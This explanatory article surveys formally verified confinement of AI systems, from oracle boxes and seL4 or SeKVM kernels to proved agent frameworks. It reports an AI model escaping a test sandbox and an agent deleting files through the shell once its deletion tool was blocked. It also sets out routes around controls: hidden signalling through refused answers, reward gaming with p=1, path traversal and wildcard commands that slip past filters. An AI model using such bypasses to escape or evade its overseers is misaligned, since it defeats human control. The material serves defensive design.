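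Many useful questions lie between these extremes because they have several correct answers. A theorem may have many valid proofs, and an AI could pick one that also contains a threat. To prevent this, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher posting as paulfchristiano (2010), proposed a filter in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*. It reveals only whether the AI has supplied a valid proof of the kind requested, and it always reports after exactly ten minutes. The overseers ask for a proof of length 1, then length 2, and so on until the AI succeeds. They then ask for a proof of that length beginning with 0, try 1 if that fails, and determine each later digit the same way. If the AI supplies a proof whenever it can, the overseers end up with the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, and the AI has no influence over which one that is.

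The AI can still influence the result by declining to give a proof. It can't fake a "yes", because the filter checks the proof, but each false "no" steers the search towards a different proof. The method takes about two questions for every bit of the proof, so these choices could add up to a long message. To prevent this, Christiano relied on using a new AI for each question and punishing any that declined, but after readers objected he added a note that the scheme "doesn't work at all".

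### Kumar's counterfactual oracle box

Kumar's 2019 slides include a verified box for the factoring task. The AI inside is an "oracle", meaning it can affect the world only by answering questions. The box follows a design by Armstrong that is meant to remove an oracle's reason to manipulate the people who read its answers.

In this design, the box sometimes erases the AI's answer before anyone reads it, and an automatic checker then rewards the AI for accuracy. If the box shows the answer to people, the AI's reward is zero. Armstrong and O'Rourke write this as R = I × S, where R is the reward, S is the accuracy score, and I is 1 if the box erases the answer and 0 otherwise.

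Only erased answers are rewarded because an answer that people read can earn a reward by changing what they do. Persuading a reader earns nothing, since the reward is already fixed at zero whenever there is a reader. If the box erases half of all answers, the correct factors earn an average of one half, and a wrong but very persuasive answer earns nothing. An AI that cares only about this reward should therefore answer as if nobody will read what it writes.

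The drawback is that the AI predicts what would happen if nobody read its prediction. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 imaginary companies in a simulation where publishing a forecast changed the result. If the network published a forecast of 6 for a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the company earned 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for erased forecasts but not for published ones. Factoring avoids this problem because a number's factors are the same whether or not anyone reads them.

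*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning. The overseers would then lose no real answers, but the variant depends on how the AI plans, whereas a box can carry out Armstrong's version from outside.

Kumar wrote the specification as a function in formal logic. In outline, it is:

```
box(query, answer, random):
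    if random is missing, or query is not a number,
       or answer is not a pair of numbers:
        print an error message
        reward = 0
    else if random < 128:
        print the pair p, q
        reward = 0
    else:
        print "(answer erased)"
        reward = 1 if p * q = query, otherwise 0
```

The third input is a random byte (0 to 255), so the box erases half the answers if every value is equally likely. The function completely determines the output, which avoids Clarkson and Schneider's trap.

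Kumar then used CakeML, a programming language with a proved compiler, to turn the function into x86 machine code, which most desktop computers run. Kumar, Myreen and colleagues had already proved in *CakeML* that an earlier implementation prints only results that the language's definition permits. The *verified CakeML compiler backend* also includes a proved library for arithmetic on numbers of any size, so a large product cannot wrap round to a wrong value, as the sum did in the search program.

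The final theorem connects the machine code itself to the function, which specifies a result for every answer the AI could give. People still have to trust that the computer loads the code correctly and that the mathematical model of x86 instructions matches the real processor.

This is a real proved gate, but it is a toy, as Kumar calls it, and its specification is weaker than the task suggests. The branch that prints an answer never multiplies p by q, so it will print any pair of numbers. This may have been deliberate, since Kumar required only that answers be well formatted, but it makes the channel much wider than one bit. Unless the part that reads the answer limits its length, the AI could encode a book in two long numbers.

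The reward function itself also fails to rule out p = 1. Since 1 × n = n, an AI could earn the full reward on every question by replying with 1 and the number it received. The proof cannot expose this flaw because the gap is in the specification. Both problems would disappear if the box accepted an answer only when 1 < p ≤ q and p × q = n, and treated everything else as the same error.

The incentive also depends on facts outside the function. If the AI could predict the random byte, it could give the right factors when the box was going to erase them and any answer it liked when people were going to read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design shuts the AI down before anyone reads the answer, while Kumar lists as extras running the AI only once and resetting it or shutting it down afterwards. The function also doesn't model time, so it doesn't limit what the AI can signal by replying early or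 late.

The function's largest omission is the rest of the box. Kumar's requirements include protecting the world from every influence of the AI except its formatted answers, but the function starts with an answer that is already a string of characters. It does not describe the program that produced the string or what else that program could reach while running. The operating system has to prevent the AI from bypassing the gate.

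## Software that has been proved to confine programs

Kumar's verified function controls what the box prints, but other software has to stop the AI from sending or writing anything by another route. On most computers, the operating system's kernel does this. It has full control of the hardware and determines which memory and devices each program may use. A program that exploits a bug in the kernel can take over the whole machine. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. The usual rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines, so even if programmers have become much more careful over the past twenty years, each of these systems has thousands of bugs.

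Heiser helped develop seL4, a kernel small enough to verify. It is a microkernel, which means it contains only what cannot work anywhere else, such as control of memory and of the messages between programs. Drivers, file systems and networking run outside it as ordinary programs. This reduces the kernel to about 10,000 lines, mostly in C. In the team's proof software, the word "sorry" marks a step that nobody has proved yet, and according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*, the last "sorry" disappeared on 29 July 2009. This made seL4 the first kernel with a machine-checked proof about its code.

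### From specification to machine code

The proof starts from an abstract specification, which describes the effect of every request a program can make to the kernel but not how the kernel achieves it. For example, the specification might treat a program's permissions as a set, while the C code stores them in tables linked by memory addresses. The team had to prove that the code refines the specification, meaning that it does only what the specification allows.

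A proof of this kind first defines which states of the code represent which states of the specification. It then covers every step that the code can take:

- Suppose the code is in a state c, which represents the specification's state a.
- The code moves to a new state, c′.
- The proof must show that the specification permits a move from a to some state a′, and that c′ represents a′.

If this holds for every step, and the code and the specification start in matching states, then every run of the code matches a run that the specification permits. The reasoning is the same as for the loop over the array. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, says that the kernel implements the specified behaviour "and nothing more". The last three words matter a great deal for a sandbox, because an undocumented extra function could be a way out.

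Most steps are correct only if the kernel's data are valid beforehand. The team therefore also proved many invariants, which are properties that hold whenever the kernel runs. The claim about i was an invariant of the loop. A kernel needs bigger ones, such as that no program can write to the page tables, which determine what memory each program can reach. A program that could write to them could give itself access to the rest of the machine's memory. Every operation has to preserve every invariant, which is probably one reason verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, as Heiser reports.

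The processor runs machine code that a compiler has translated from C, and the compiler is hundreds of thousands of lines long and likely to have bugs. The seL4 team built a tool that proves the compiled machine code behaves as the main proof assumes the C code does, rather than trying to verify the compiler. If the compiler makes a mistake that changes the kernel's behaviour, this second proof fails.

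### The security theorems

The team also proved that the specification enforces integrity and confidentiality, because a correct implementation of a bad specification would be useless as a sandbox. Both properties depend on capabilities, which are tokens kept by the kernel. Each capability refers to one object, such as a page of memory or a channel to another program, and lists what its holder may do with it. A program cannot access an object without a capability for it. The theorems show that no program can change or learn data without this authority, but they do not cover timing and other physical channels that the mathematical model omits.

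A box for an AI could use separate components for the AI, the gate and the network driver. The overseers would give the AI a channel only to the gate, and only the gate would have a channel to the driver, so whatever the AI did, it could affect the driver only through the gate. This design applies Rushby's channel control on a kernel that is already in use.

The theorems hold only if somebody sets the system up correctly. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* gives two of the conditions. Isolated components must not have write access to each other, and confidentiality holds between whole security domains, which the kernel schedules separately, but not between every pair of threads. seL4 has a verified program that configures the machine at boot to match a description of who may access what. Such a program would rule out a network connection missing from the description, but it would set up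 one that the description included by mistake.

### What the guarantee covers today

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009. In the same period, people found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel, including the boot code. The foundation has an interest in seL4's reputation, but anyone can inspect the code and proofs, and others have attacked the system. At a hacking conference in 2021, the US military research agency DARPA invited people to steal a drone protected by seL4, and nobody compromised it.

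Recent bugs follow the same pattern. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists a flaw that let a program with certain permissions crash the kernel on older Arm processors. It affected verified versions too, because it was in an operation that the proof assumes is correct. Another flaw, in an unverified x86 version, let a malicious virtual machine run its own code in the kernel with the cooperation of the program managing it. The next release followed an audit of the code outside the proofs, and the developers thanked Anthropic for reporting several of the problems. A proof seems to limit attackers to the unproved parts, as its supporters hope, but even in this tiny kernel those parts contained a flaw that allowed a complete escape.

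A user also has to choose the right processor. The table draws on the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* and this year's announcements, and its last column draws on Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*.

| Processor type | Code matches specification | Integrity | Confidentiality | Proof reaches machine code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, without virtual machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
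| 32-bit Arm, with virtual machines | Yes | No | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes | Yes, since 2026 | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes | No | No | No |

All of these proofs assume that the kernel runs on a single processor core. None of them covers the kernel's start-up or the hardware that limits which memory a device can reach. Many AI servers use x86 processors, the type with the fewest proofs, and run on dozens of cores, which no proof covers.

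The first proof took 11 person-years, by Heiser's count, and ran to about 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C. The proofs have since passed a million lines as the team has added features and support for more processors.

### A verified core inside an ordinary hypervisor

Cloud companies separate their customers with hypervisors, which run several virtual machines on one computer. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, has more than two million lines of code, counting the parts of Linux it relies on. In *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (2021), Li, Li and colleagues report that verifying the 9,000 lines of seL4 took ten person-years. At that rate, verifying KVM would take more than 2,000 person-years, so they looked for a way to leave most of it unverified.

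They split KVM in two. A small core called KCore runs in the processor's hypervisor mode and controls the page tables. Everything else, including Linux, went into KServ, which runs at a lower privilege level and which nobody has to trust. KServ still schedules the virtual machines and allocates their memory. But when KServ assigns a page of memory to a virtual machine, KCore blocks KServ from accessing it, and wipes the page before anything else can use it. KCore also saves and hides the contents of the processor's registers whenever a virtual machine stops running.

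KCore has 3,800 lines of code, less than 0.2% of the original, plus a cryptographic library that other researchers had already verified. The proof took two person-years. It shows that each virtual machine's private data stay confidential and intact whatever the other virtual machines or KServ do, even if KServ is full of bugs or under an attacker's control. The resulting system, SeKVM, runs unmodified operating systems at close to the speed of ordinary KVM.

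Most of the bugs that Li and colleagues found in their own early versions emerged while they were proving these security properties. The earlier proof that the code matched its specification had not exposed them, because the specification was insecure too.

Refinement is harder to prove when a machine has several processor cores. Suppose KCore should give a virtual machine page 7, which is free. Faulty code first enters page 8, which holds another customer's secrets, in the table and corrects the entry a moment later. A proof that compares only the states before and after the operation would miss the error. But the virtual machine may be running on a second core at the same time, and can read page 8 before the correction. A software lock on the table doesn't prevent this, because the hardware looks up addresses without checking the lock. Li and colleagues therefore required their proofs to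 account for every intermediate change that might be visible to another core.

The proof also has to allow for information released on purpose. For example, a virtual machine can encrypt its data and hand them to KServ to store on a disk. The encrypted data depend on the secret, so plain noninterference fails even though the secret is safe. The proof therefore replaces the encrypted data with an arbitrary number that does not depend on the secret. Anything else KServ can read that still varies with the secret must be a leak.

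The companion paper, *Formally Verified Memory Protection for a Commodity Multiprocessor Hypervisor* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), covers hardware features that earlier proofs had left out. Most earlier systems were limited to one processor, and none of those it surveys modelled multi-level page tables shared between processors, tagged TLBs or writeback caches. Each of these can cause a leak. A TLB stores recently used address translations, and its tags show which virtual machine each translation belongs to. If KCore takes a page away from a virtual machine without clearing the old translation, the machine can go on reading the page after it has passed to another owner. With a writeback cache, the zeros that KCore writes to wipe a page may at first exist only in the cache, while main memory still holds the secret. A read that bypasses the cache would find it, so KCore has to force the zeros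 through to memory.

SeKVM's proof assumes that the compiler and hardware are correct, and it excludes side channels. A more basic limitation for AI is that the theorem protects a virtual machine from its surroundings, while a sandbox has to protect the surroundings from the virtual machine. If an AI ran in one of SeKVM's virtual machines, the other customers' private data would be safe from it. But KServ operates the network devices, so an AI that took control of KServ through one of its many possible bugs could reach the internet without violating the theorem. To confine an AI, the verified part would also have to control the AI's communication with the outside.

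### Down to the processor

The largest assumption shared by the seL4 and SeKVM proofs is that the processor works correctly. Kumar and colleagues showed that a proof can cover the processor's design too. They designed a simple processor called Silver and proved that its circuit design carries out its instructions correctly. The CakeML compiler produces code for Silver, and a few verified routines for reading and writing take the place of an operating system. The sorting program described earlier ran on this system. They also ran the CakeML compiler itself on Silver, which suggests that the method is not limited to small programs.

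Because of the proof, people don't have to trust the program, the compiler, the program loader or the processor design. It only goes as far as a description of the circuit in Verilog, a standard language for designing hardware. People still have to trust the commercial tools that turn this description into settings for a chip that engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

Silver doesn't provide a sandbox by itself. Its theorem concerns a known, verified program running alone, whereas the program in an AI's sandbox is unverified and may write new machine code while running. A sandbox built on Silver would still need something like seL4 to confine that code, and Kumar lists concurrency and getting different systems to work together among what remains hard to verify.

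### The machine that runs a frontier model

The most capable AI models run on accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of calculations in parallel. These are usually spread over many computers and connected by fast networks. Each accelerator needs a driver and has its own firmware, which is software stored on the device. Even without any of this, an ordinary operating system is thousands of times larger than seL4.

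| Software | Lines of code | Effort to verify |
|---|---|---|
| SeKVM's core | 3,800 | 2 person-years |
| CertiKOS, another research kernel | 6,500 | 3 person-years |
| seL4, first proof | 8,500 to 9,000 | 10 or 11 person-years |
| KVM with its parts of Linux | more than 2 million | nobody has verified all of it |
| A mainstream operating system | tens of millions | nobody has verified one |

The estimate of 2,000 person-years for KVM is also optimistic, because it assumes that effort grows in proportion to size. If KVM's specification were as much larger than seL4's as its code is, Heiser's square law would give about half a million person-years. In theory, dividing a system into k equal parts and verifying each separately cuts the total effort to 1/k. Getting back to 2,000 person-years would mean dividing KVM into about 220 parts the size of seL4, and specifying how they fit together would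 have to take no extra work. Heiser calls this sort of calculation highly optimistic. All these figures come from people writing proofs largely by hand, and AI is reducing the work that proofs require.

But a boundary proof only needs to cover the code that enforces the boundary, so comparing whole systems overstates the task. SeKVM left more than 99% of KVM unproved. LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, can run an unmodified Linux graphics driver inside a virtual machine, where its bugs cannot compromise the rest of the system. One could treat an accelerator's driver the same way, or draw the boundary around an entire cluster of machines and prove only the gate at its edge, so that the size of the software inside would hardly affect how much had to be proved.

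Some of the difficulty remains however small the core is. An accelerator reads and writes memory without going through the kernel, so the boundary depends on the IOMMU, hardware that limits which memory each device can reach, and on the software that configures it. SeKVM's proof covers that software, but the verified versions of seL4 do not include it. Separate networks between accelerators add another path, and so do the connections that data-centre staff use to manage machines remotely. Somebody has to remove each of these paths or include it in the proof.

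Concurrency is still a problem for seL4. Its developers are verifying a design that runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core. The alternative, sharing one kernel that only one core can use at a time, can slow critical operations by around 50%, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The abstracts also call the use of seL4 on large servers "underexplored".

A proof applies only to the version of the software that was proved, so updates require continuing proof work. seL4 had at least three major releases in 2026. Its largest new feature, better control over how much processor time each program gets, took years to verify, and until this year anyone who used it was running an unverified kernel. Dividing software into layers reduces the work. Li and colleagues verified SeKVM for two versions of Linux and had to redo the proofs only for the parts that had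 changed. A company that changes its AI servers every week would need to keep those changes out of the verified core.

Closed components raise a different problem. Verifying a driver requires an exact description of how the device behaves, and manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong or incomplete, according to the summit programme. One group in Sydney avoids this by deriving the description from the circuits of an open-source chip, but nobody outside the manufacturer can do the same for an accelerator with a secret design. Smaller drivers would help. A second-year student wrote a 569-line Ethernet driver for LionsOS, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775 lines. For accelerators, though, it is probably more promising to assume that the driver and the device are hostile and rely on the IOMMU.

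### Checking for one kind of mistake

Some checks that take far less work are also called formal verification. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos escaped from a sandbox during a test in which Anthropic had told it to try. In response, *Mythos and the Unverified Cage* (Blain, 2026) presented COBALT, a tool that looks for arithmetic mistakes in C and C++ code. Blain works for a company that sells formal verification.

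A typical mistake is to calculate n × 16 as a 32-bit number when reserving memory for n records of 16 bytes each. If n is 2^28 + 1, the true product is 2^32 + 16, which does not fit, and the result wraps round to 16. The program then reserves room for one record but writes more than 268 million. COBALT turns the calculation into a formula and gives it to Z3, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Z3 finds a value of n that causes an overflow. If the programmer adds a check that n is less than 2^28, Z3 proves that no such value exists.

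The method finds real mistakes. In NASA flight software, COBALT flagged a safety check that doubles a number which may already be too large to double, although a comment in the code reads "Now safe to compute size * 2". COBALT also found a fault in wolfSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, which the library's developers fixed.

None of Blain's four case studies is AI sandbox code. Anthropic has not published how Mythos got out, and Blain says the argument that COBALT would have caught the flaw assumes the flaw was arithmetic. Z3 also analyzes short formulas extracted from the code, so it may miss a check elsewhere in the program that makes the overflow impossible, or a different mistake that makes it worse.

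Even a perfect tool of this kind would prove something much weaker than seL4's theorems. A correct refinement proof implies that the kernel has no overflows, buffer overruns or invalid memory references, but a program without these errors can still violate its specification. For example, a program that forwards everything the AI writes to the internet may contain no arithmetic mistakes. An overflow check would also not have detected the open internet connection in Anthropic's own tests. "Formally verified sandbox" could describe anything from one checked multiplication to a proof about the whole boundary, so a buyer should ask which theorem was proved.

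### Agents on verified isolation

Agents are easier to confine than the models behind them. An agent's program and tools can run in a virtual machine on an ordinary processor and call the model over a network. A sandbox around them therefore needs no accelerators, but it also leaves the model's own servers outside.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a guide to running agents on company servers, recommends two mature options for agents that execute code. gVisor puts a substitute kernel between the agent and the real kernel, and Kata Containers gives each agent a small virtual machine. Both make escape harder by exposing less code to attack, but neither has a proof covering its whole boundary.

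Amazon's cloud business, AWS, now offers something closer to one. In June 2026 it made its Nitro Isolation Engine available on all servers with its Graviton5 processor. InfoQ (2026) reports that these are the first servers in a major public cloud with formally verified isolation between virtual machines. The design resembles SeKVM's. In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) describes a small program, written in Rust, that sits beneath the main hypervisor and controls the page tables, and acknowledges a debt to both seL4 and SeKVM. AWS is marketing Graviton5 for AI agents, according to The Mainstream's *AWS launches Graviton5 with 192 cores and formally verified VM isolation technology*.

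The proof runs to about 330,000 lines, up from 260,000 in December 2025. Chong, Dockins and colleagues, who presented it at a conference this year, list confidentiality, integrity and correct behaviour among the properties they proved. They have not yet covered device management or most handling of interrupts, the signals devices use to get the processor's attention. Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor, but the proof covers only the isolation engine's core operations for starting, running and stopping virtual machines, and it assumes that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct. Even so, any company can rent the system, which is a large step beyond a research prototype.

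Like SeKVM, Nitro's engine protects each customer's data from everyone else, but its theorems do not cover what an agent sends over a network connection that its owner has given it. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) addresses that problem. It assumes that the agent has already taken over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel, and puts a second virtual machine between the agent and the outside world. All of the agent's files and network traffic pass through this second machine, which checks each request against the user's policy, keeps the passwords and records what happened. Special processor features separate the two machines from each other and from the computer's operating system, which may also be hostile.

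In tests on a small development board, the design cut network throughput by half or more, while the added delay for short messages and the loss in file performance stayed under 15%. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that the hardware, the firmware and everything in the second virtual machine, including its kernel, can be trusted. They also acknowledge that an agent working with a hostile host could still signal through the timing of its requests. A verified kernel in the second machine would remove one of the larger assumptions. Researchers at the Fraunhofer institute AISEC have been adapting seL4 to run inside this kind of protected virtual machine on AMD processors. These use the x86 architecture, for which seL4 has the fewest proofs, as the table above shows.

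## A proved layer between the model and its tools

A language model produces only text. When an agent reads a file or sends an email, another program, the agentic framework, interprets the model's text as a request and carries it out. Kernels and hypervisors control the machine the framework runs on, but rules about memory pages and devices are a clumsy way to state that an agent may look up a customer's order but not refund it.

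Moon and Varshney propose proving the framework itself, a method they call containment verification. The proof covers the ordinary code that carries out the agent's actions and assumes nothing about the model, so nobody has to understand the neural network.

### A model that might request anything

The method starts from a fixed list of the actions that a model can request, the typed action interface. "Typed" means that every action has a declared form, such as Read followed by a file path. Here is the main loop of a simple agent that may read files in a folder called /work and use two tools, one that searches text and one that counts words:

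```
steps = 0
while steps < 20:
    steps = steps + 1
    action = ask_model()
    if action is Read(path) and path starts with "/work/":
        read the file at path
    else if action is Call(tool) and tool is "search" or "count":
        run that tool
    else:
        do nothing
```

Reading a file and running a tool are boundary events, the points where the loop interacts with anything outside itself. The safety predicate is the condition these events must meet. For this agent, every path must start with /work/, every tool must be on the list, and the loop must take at most 20 steps.

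The proof has to establish this without assuming anything about what `ask_model()` will return. It uses havoc semantics, under which each call may return any value of the declared type. The loop reads a file only in the first branch, whose condition includes the check on the path. It runs a tool only in the second branch, which checks the name. The third branch does nothing. The loop begins another round only when `steps` is below 20, so `steps` never passes 20.

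Suppose the programmer had left out the path check because the model's instructions tell it to stay inside /work/. The model might comply in thousands of tests, but the proof would still fail, because it has to cover every value of type Action, including a request to read the system's password file.

### The theorem

Real frameworks keep histories and queues and have many more branches, so Moon and Varshney divide the proof between two models of the framework. The abstract model is simple and contains little besides the rules. The concrete model follows the working loop in detail. Each one receives an action, produces an event and moves to a new state, and each has its own version of the policy. The theorem has two assumptions:

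- **Safety of the abstract model.** Every step of the abstract model obeys the abstract policy, for every possible sequence of actions.
- **Refinement.** The two models start in matching states. From matching states, whenever the concrete model takes a step on some action, the abstract model can take a step on the same action, with a matching event, and end in a matching state. If the abstract policy permits the abstract step, the concrete policy permits the concrete one.

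The conclusion is that every step of the concrete model obeys the concrete policy, whatever AI supplies the actions.

The proof is by induction. Let the AI's actions be a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on.

1. Before any action, the two models are in matching states.
2. The concrete model takes a step on a₀. By refinement, the abstract model can also take a step on a₀, and the two states still match.
3. The same reasoning applies to a₁, then a₂, and to every later action. This builds a run of the abstract model that uses exactly the AI's actions.
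4. The first assumption covers every sequence of actions, including this one, so every step of the abstract run obeys the policy.
5. By the last part of refinement, every step of the concrete run does too.

The fourth step depends on havoc semantics. If the abstract proof had covered only the requests a sensible model would make, an AI could get around the proof by making a strange one.

This is the same kind of refinement as in the seL4 proof. The policy applies to each run separately, so it is preserved under refinement, unlike noninterference. For the same reason, it cannot express every rule about secrets. The agent above could read a confidential file in /work and pass its contents to the search tool without breaking any of the three rules.

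### The PocketFlow proof

Moon and Varshney tried the method on PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines. PocketFlow represents an agent's job as a graph of small tasks, and the action each task returns determines which task runs next. The interface they verified has four types of action, and the policy has the three rules from the example: the agent may read only files under the workspace folder, use only tools on an approved list, and take only a limited number of steps.

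Moon and Varshney ran their pipeline twice on each of two test workflows: a file-reading agent and an agent that retrieves documents to answer questions. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, confirmed every final proof, taking between 1.2 and 2.5 seconds for each path through the workflow. AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and in one run a rule held only because it applied to nothing. Moon and Varshney believe this is the first deductive proof of an agentic framework, and it is a very small one. They plan to test larger frameworks, with dozens of action types, next.

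The verified loop is written in Dafny, which translates it into Python. Moon and Varshney fed the Python version a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. No proof covers the translation, so people have to trust Dafny's verifier and compiler. *Verified VCG and Verified Compiler for Dafny* (2025) addresses this part of the trusted base with tools that have their own proofs.

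People also have to trust the parser, which turns the model's raw text into an action. The theorem covers only what happens after the parser has finished. A badly written parser that evaluated the text as Python code would let the model run any program before the proved loop received anything. The parser is small, but it handles hostile input directly, so it deserves at least as much scrutiny as the loop.

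The policy itself also needs scrutiny, because a proof assistant would accept a flawed rule. In the published theorem, the reading rule requires each recorded path to "start with" the workspace folder. If this only compares characters, the path /work/../etc/passwd passes, even though the two dots mean "go up one folder" and the path leads out of /work to the system's list of users. The framework could prevent this by working out the real location before checking it. It would also have to handle links, which are entries in one folder that point to files in another, because the text of a path doesn't show whether it includes a link.

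### Adding a shell

A shell is the program behind a computer's command line. It can run any other program on the machine, which makes it very useful to an agent. Suppose the programmer adds a third action to the example, Shell(command), and permits every command.

Dafny would verify the new loop as easily as the old one. Every Read event would still involve a path under /work/. But the agent could now request the command `cat /etc/passwd`, which prints the same forbidden file without producing a Read event, and another command could send the file to a stranger. The guarantee would still limit the agent to 20 commands, but the first could start a program that runs for a month. The theorem would still be true, but it would rule out almost nothing the agent could do in the world. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that with a general shell in the interface, the guarantee is only as good as the shell.

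The programmer could try to filter the commands. A rule that rejects anything containing "/etc/" would stop the command above but not `cat /e*c/passwd`, because the shell expands `/e*c` to `/etc`. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) reports that developers blocked their agent's file-deletion tool, then found that the agent could still delete files through the shell. The halting problem rules out a filter that classifies every command correctly. A filter that rejects every command it does not recognise brings the programmer back to a short list of approved actions.

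An agent can also get the equivalent of a shell by combining other tools. Many coding agents have one tool that writes files and another that runs a project's tests. Tests are programs, so an agent that can write a test and then run it can run anything. Neither tool looks like a shell, and a policy that checks only the names of tools would approve both. *Metis* (2026) describes the general problem that an agent can often get the same effect through several tools that face different checks.

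One remedy is to check effects at a lower level, where they look the same whichever tool caused them. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts a tool's requests to the operating system before the kernel acts on them, so it can stop the forbidden read inside a long command and let the rest continue. But a language model decides on requests that the starting profile does not cover, so *AgentBouncer* offers no proof. *Kairos* (2026) puts its monitor on the host, which all of the agent's input and output must pass through, because a monitor among the tools covers only the actions that an agent declares.

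### What a narrow interface costs

If narrow interfaces were just as useful, everybody could simply use them. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, measured the difference. They gave two models the same office tasks with different interfaces. TheAgentCompany simulates a software company, and APEX-Agents consists of work in banking, consulting and law. One interface offered only typed tools. Another let the model write programs, but those programs could act only through the typed tools. A third offered only a shell called bash. The scores, in per cent, were:

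| Interface | TheAgentCompany, Opus-4.8 | TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | APEX-Agents, Opus-4.8 | APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed tools | 44.9 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 39.8 |
| Programs limited to typed tools | 52.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 | 37.8 |
| Shell | 69.4 | 67.1 | 48.5 | 44.6 |

The shell also used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models process and companies charge for) than direct calls to typed tools. Companies that want their agents to get work done would be reluctant to accept a loss of more than 20 points.

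The gap may be partly due to the particular tools. TheAgentCompany came without a typed catalogue, so Mak and colleagues wrote one with 60 tools, and someone else might have written a better one. On APEX-Agents, which has its own typed tools, the shell's lead was only five to seven points. The models matter too. *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) found that a full set of tools raised a Mistral model's success on one coding benchmark by 23.2% compared with a shell alone. That set included a shell, so the result shows that typed tools can help alongside a shell but doesn't show that they can replace it. In *The Devil Is in the Interface* (2026), small single-purpose tools made two open-weight models more likely to solve a coding task on all five attempts.

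Mak and colleagues recommend a shell where people can isolate whatever it runs, and programs limited to an approved catalogue where security rules require one. A design could combine the two by giving the agent a shell on a virtual machine with no network, and making a narrow proved interface the only route from that machine to anything else. The agent would be free to write and run code, while the theorem would cover every email, payment or published file. This works well for analysing a spreadsheet, but it helps less with the tasks in TheAgentCompany, where agents often used the shell to contact other services, because those actions would have to go through the narrow interface.

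### Does the guarantee weaken as models improve?

Moon and Varshney argue that most approaches to AI safety assume things about the model, for example that its stated reasoning reflects its real reasoning, and that these assumptions become harder to check as models become more capable. Their guarantee rests on ordinary code matching its specification, and installing a better model does not affect that match. In a seminar announcement, Moon states that the proof applies whether the system is "narrow, general, superintelligent, aligned, misaligned, or adversarial". Both the announcement and the paper's abstract limit the guarantee to the modelled action boundary.

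That limit matters because the proof assumes but does not establish effect exclusivity, which means that every effect the agent can have on the outside world must pass through the proved interface. A Python program can normally open files and network connections from any line, so a single library that handles the model's text and also fetches web addresses would be a second way out. Moon and Varshney list other exceptions, including kernel bugs and hardware faults, and recommend running the framework inside a sandbox. Verified isolation like seL4's could supply much of what is missing.

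Computer scientists have called this idea complete mediation since the 1970s. *CONTINUITY* (2026), which describes a system of signed permits for agents' actions, includes a simple demonstration of why it matters. When there was a direct route around the checks, the forbidden effect occurred even though every check on the normal route still worked.

The logs would not reveal the problem either. As *Safe Skill Retirement for Physical Agents* (2026) points out, records of the normal route look the same whether an agent behaved safely or used an unobserved bypass. The PocketFlow tests have the same limitation, because they examined the events that the loop recorded, and an action that bypassed the loop would have left no record there. Overseers have to establish effect exclusivity by examining the machine, and then maintain it. If the agent can write to the folder that holds the framework's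 code, it could remove the checks partway through a job.

So the claim about capability is only partly right. Let p be the probability that a bypass exists, and q the probability that the model finds and uses it if it does. The chance of an escape by this route is p × q. A better model raises q but does not change p, as long as the machine stays the same. If p is 2% and a weak model would find and use the bypass one time in a hundred, the risk is 0.02%. For a model that would certainly find and use it, the risk is 2%.

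This is still an advantage, because the risk from a bypass cannot exceed p however capable the model becomes, and engineers can work on reducing p before the model exists. A defence that depends on the model's good behaviour has no such limit. But nobody knows p, because any estimate depends on the overseers' own search for bypasses.

The ceiling also applies only to bypasses. A more capable model can do more with the actions it is allowed, and the theorem does not cover truthfulness or manipulation. *A Contract-Centered Architecture for Scalable and Manageable Agentic Runtimes* (2026) also acknowledges that, in its own design, complete mediation does not prevent an authorised action from being harmful.

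### Proving each action, and tracking data

Containment verification fixes the rules in advance and proves once that the framework enforces them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) instead requires the agent to supply, before each tool runs, a machine-checkable proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. A small proof checker then accepts or rejects the proof.

In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, and may send the family's passport only to the consulate. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission. Nobody has rated the hotel, so the statement the agent must prove is false and the booking does not go through. Later the agent receives a malicious email requesting the passport and tries to send it, but the attempt fails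 in the same way. The checker blocks both actions without needing to detect the conflict of interest or the trick.

This allows looser rules than a list of approved actions. The contract needs no limit on individual payments, because an agent that has already committed 900 euros can make any further payment it can prove will keep the total, including fees, within 2,000. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds for every agent, however hostile. Their proof also assumes isolation, which plays the same role as effect exclusivity. If the agent had its own access to a mailbox, it could delete messages while a tool was reading them, and a description of the tool alone would no longer be accurate. The proof also needs a correct model of every tool. A general shell would be as hard to handle here as in PocketFlow, because a model broad enough to cover every command would leave the agent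 unable to prove much about any of them.

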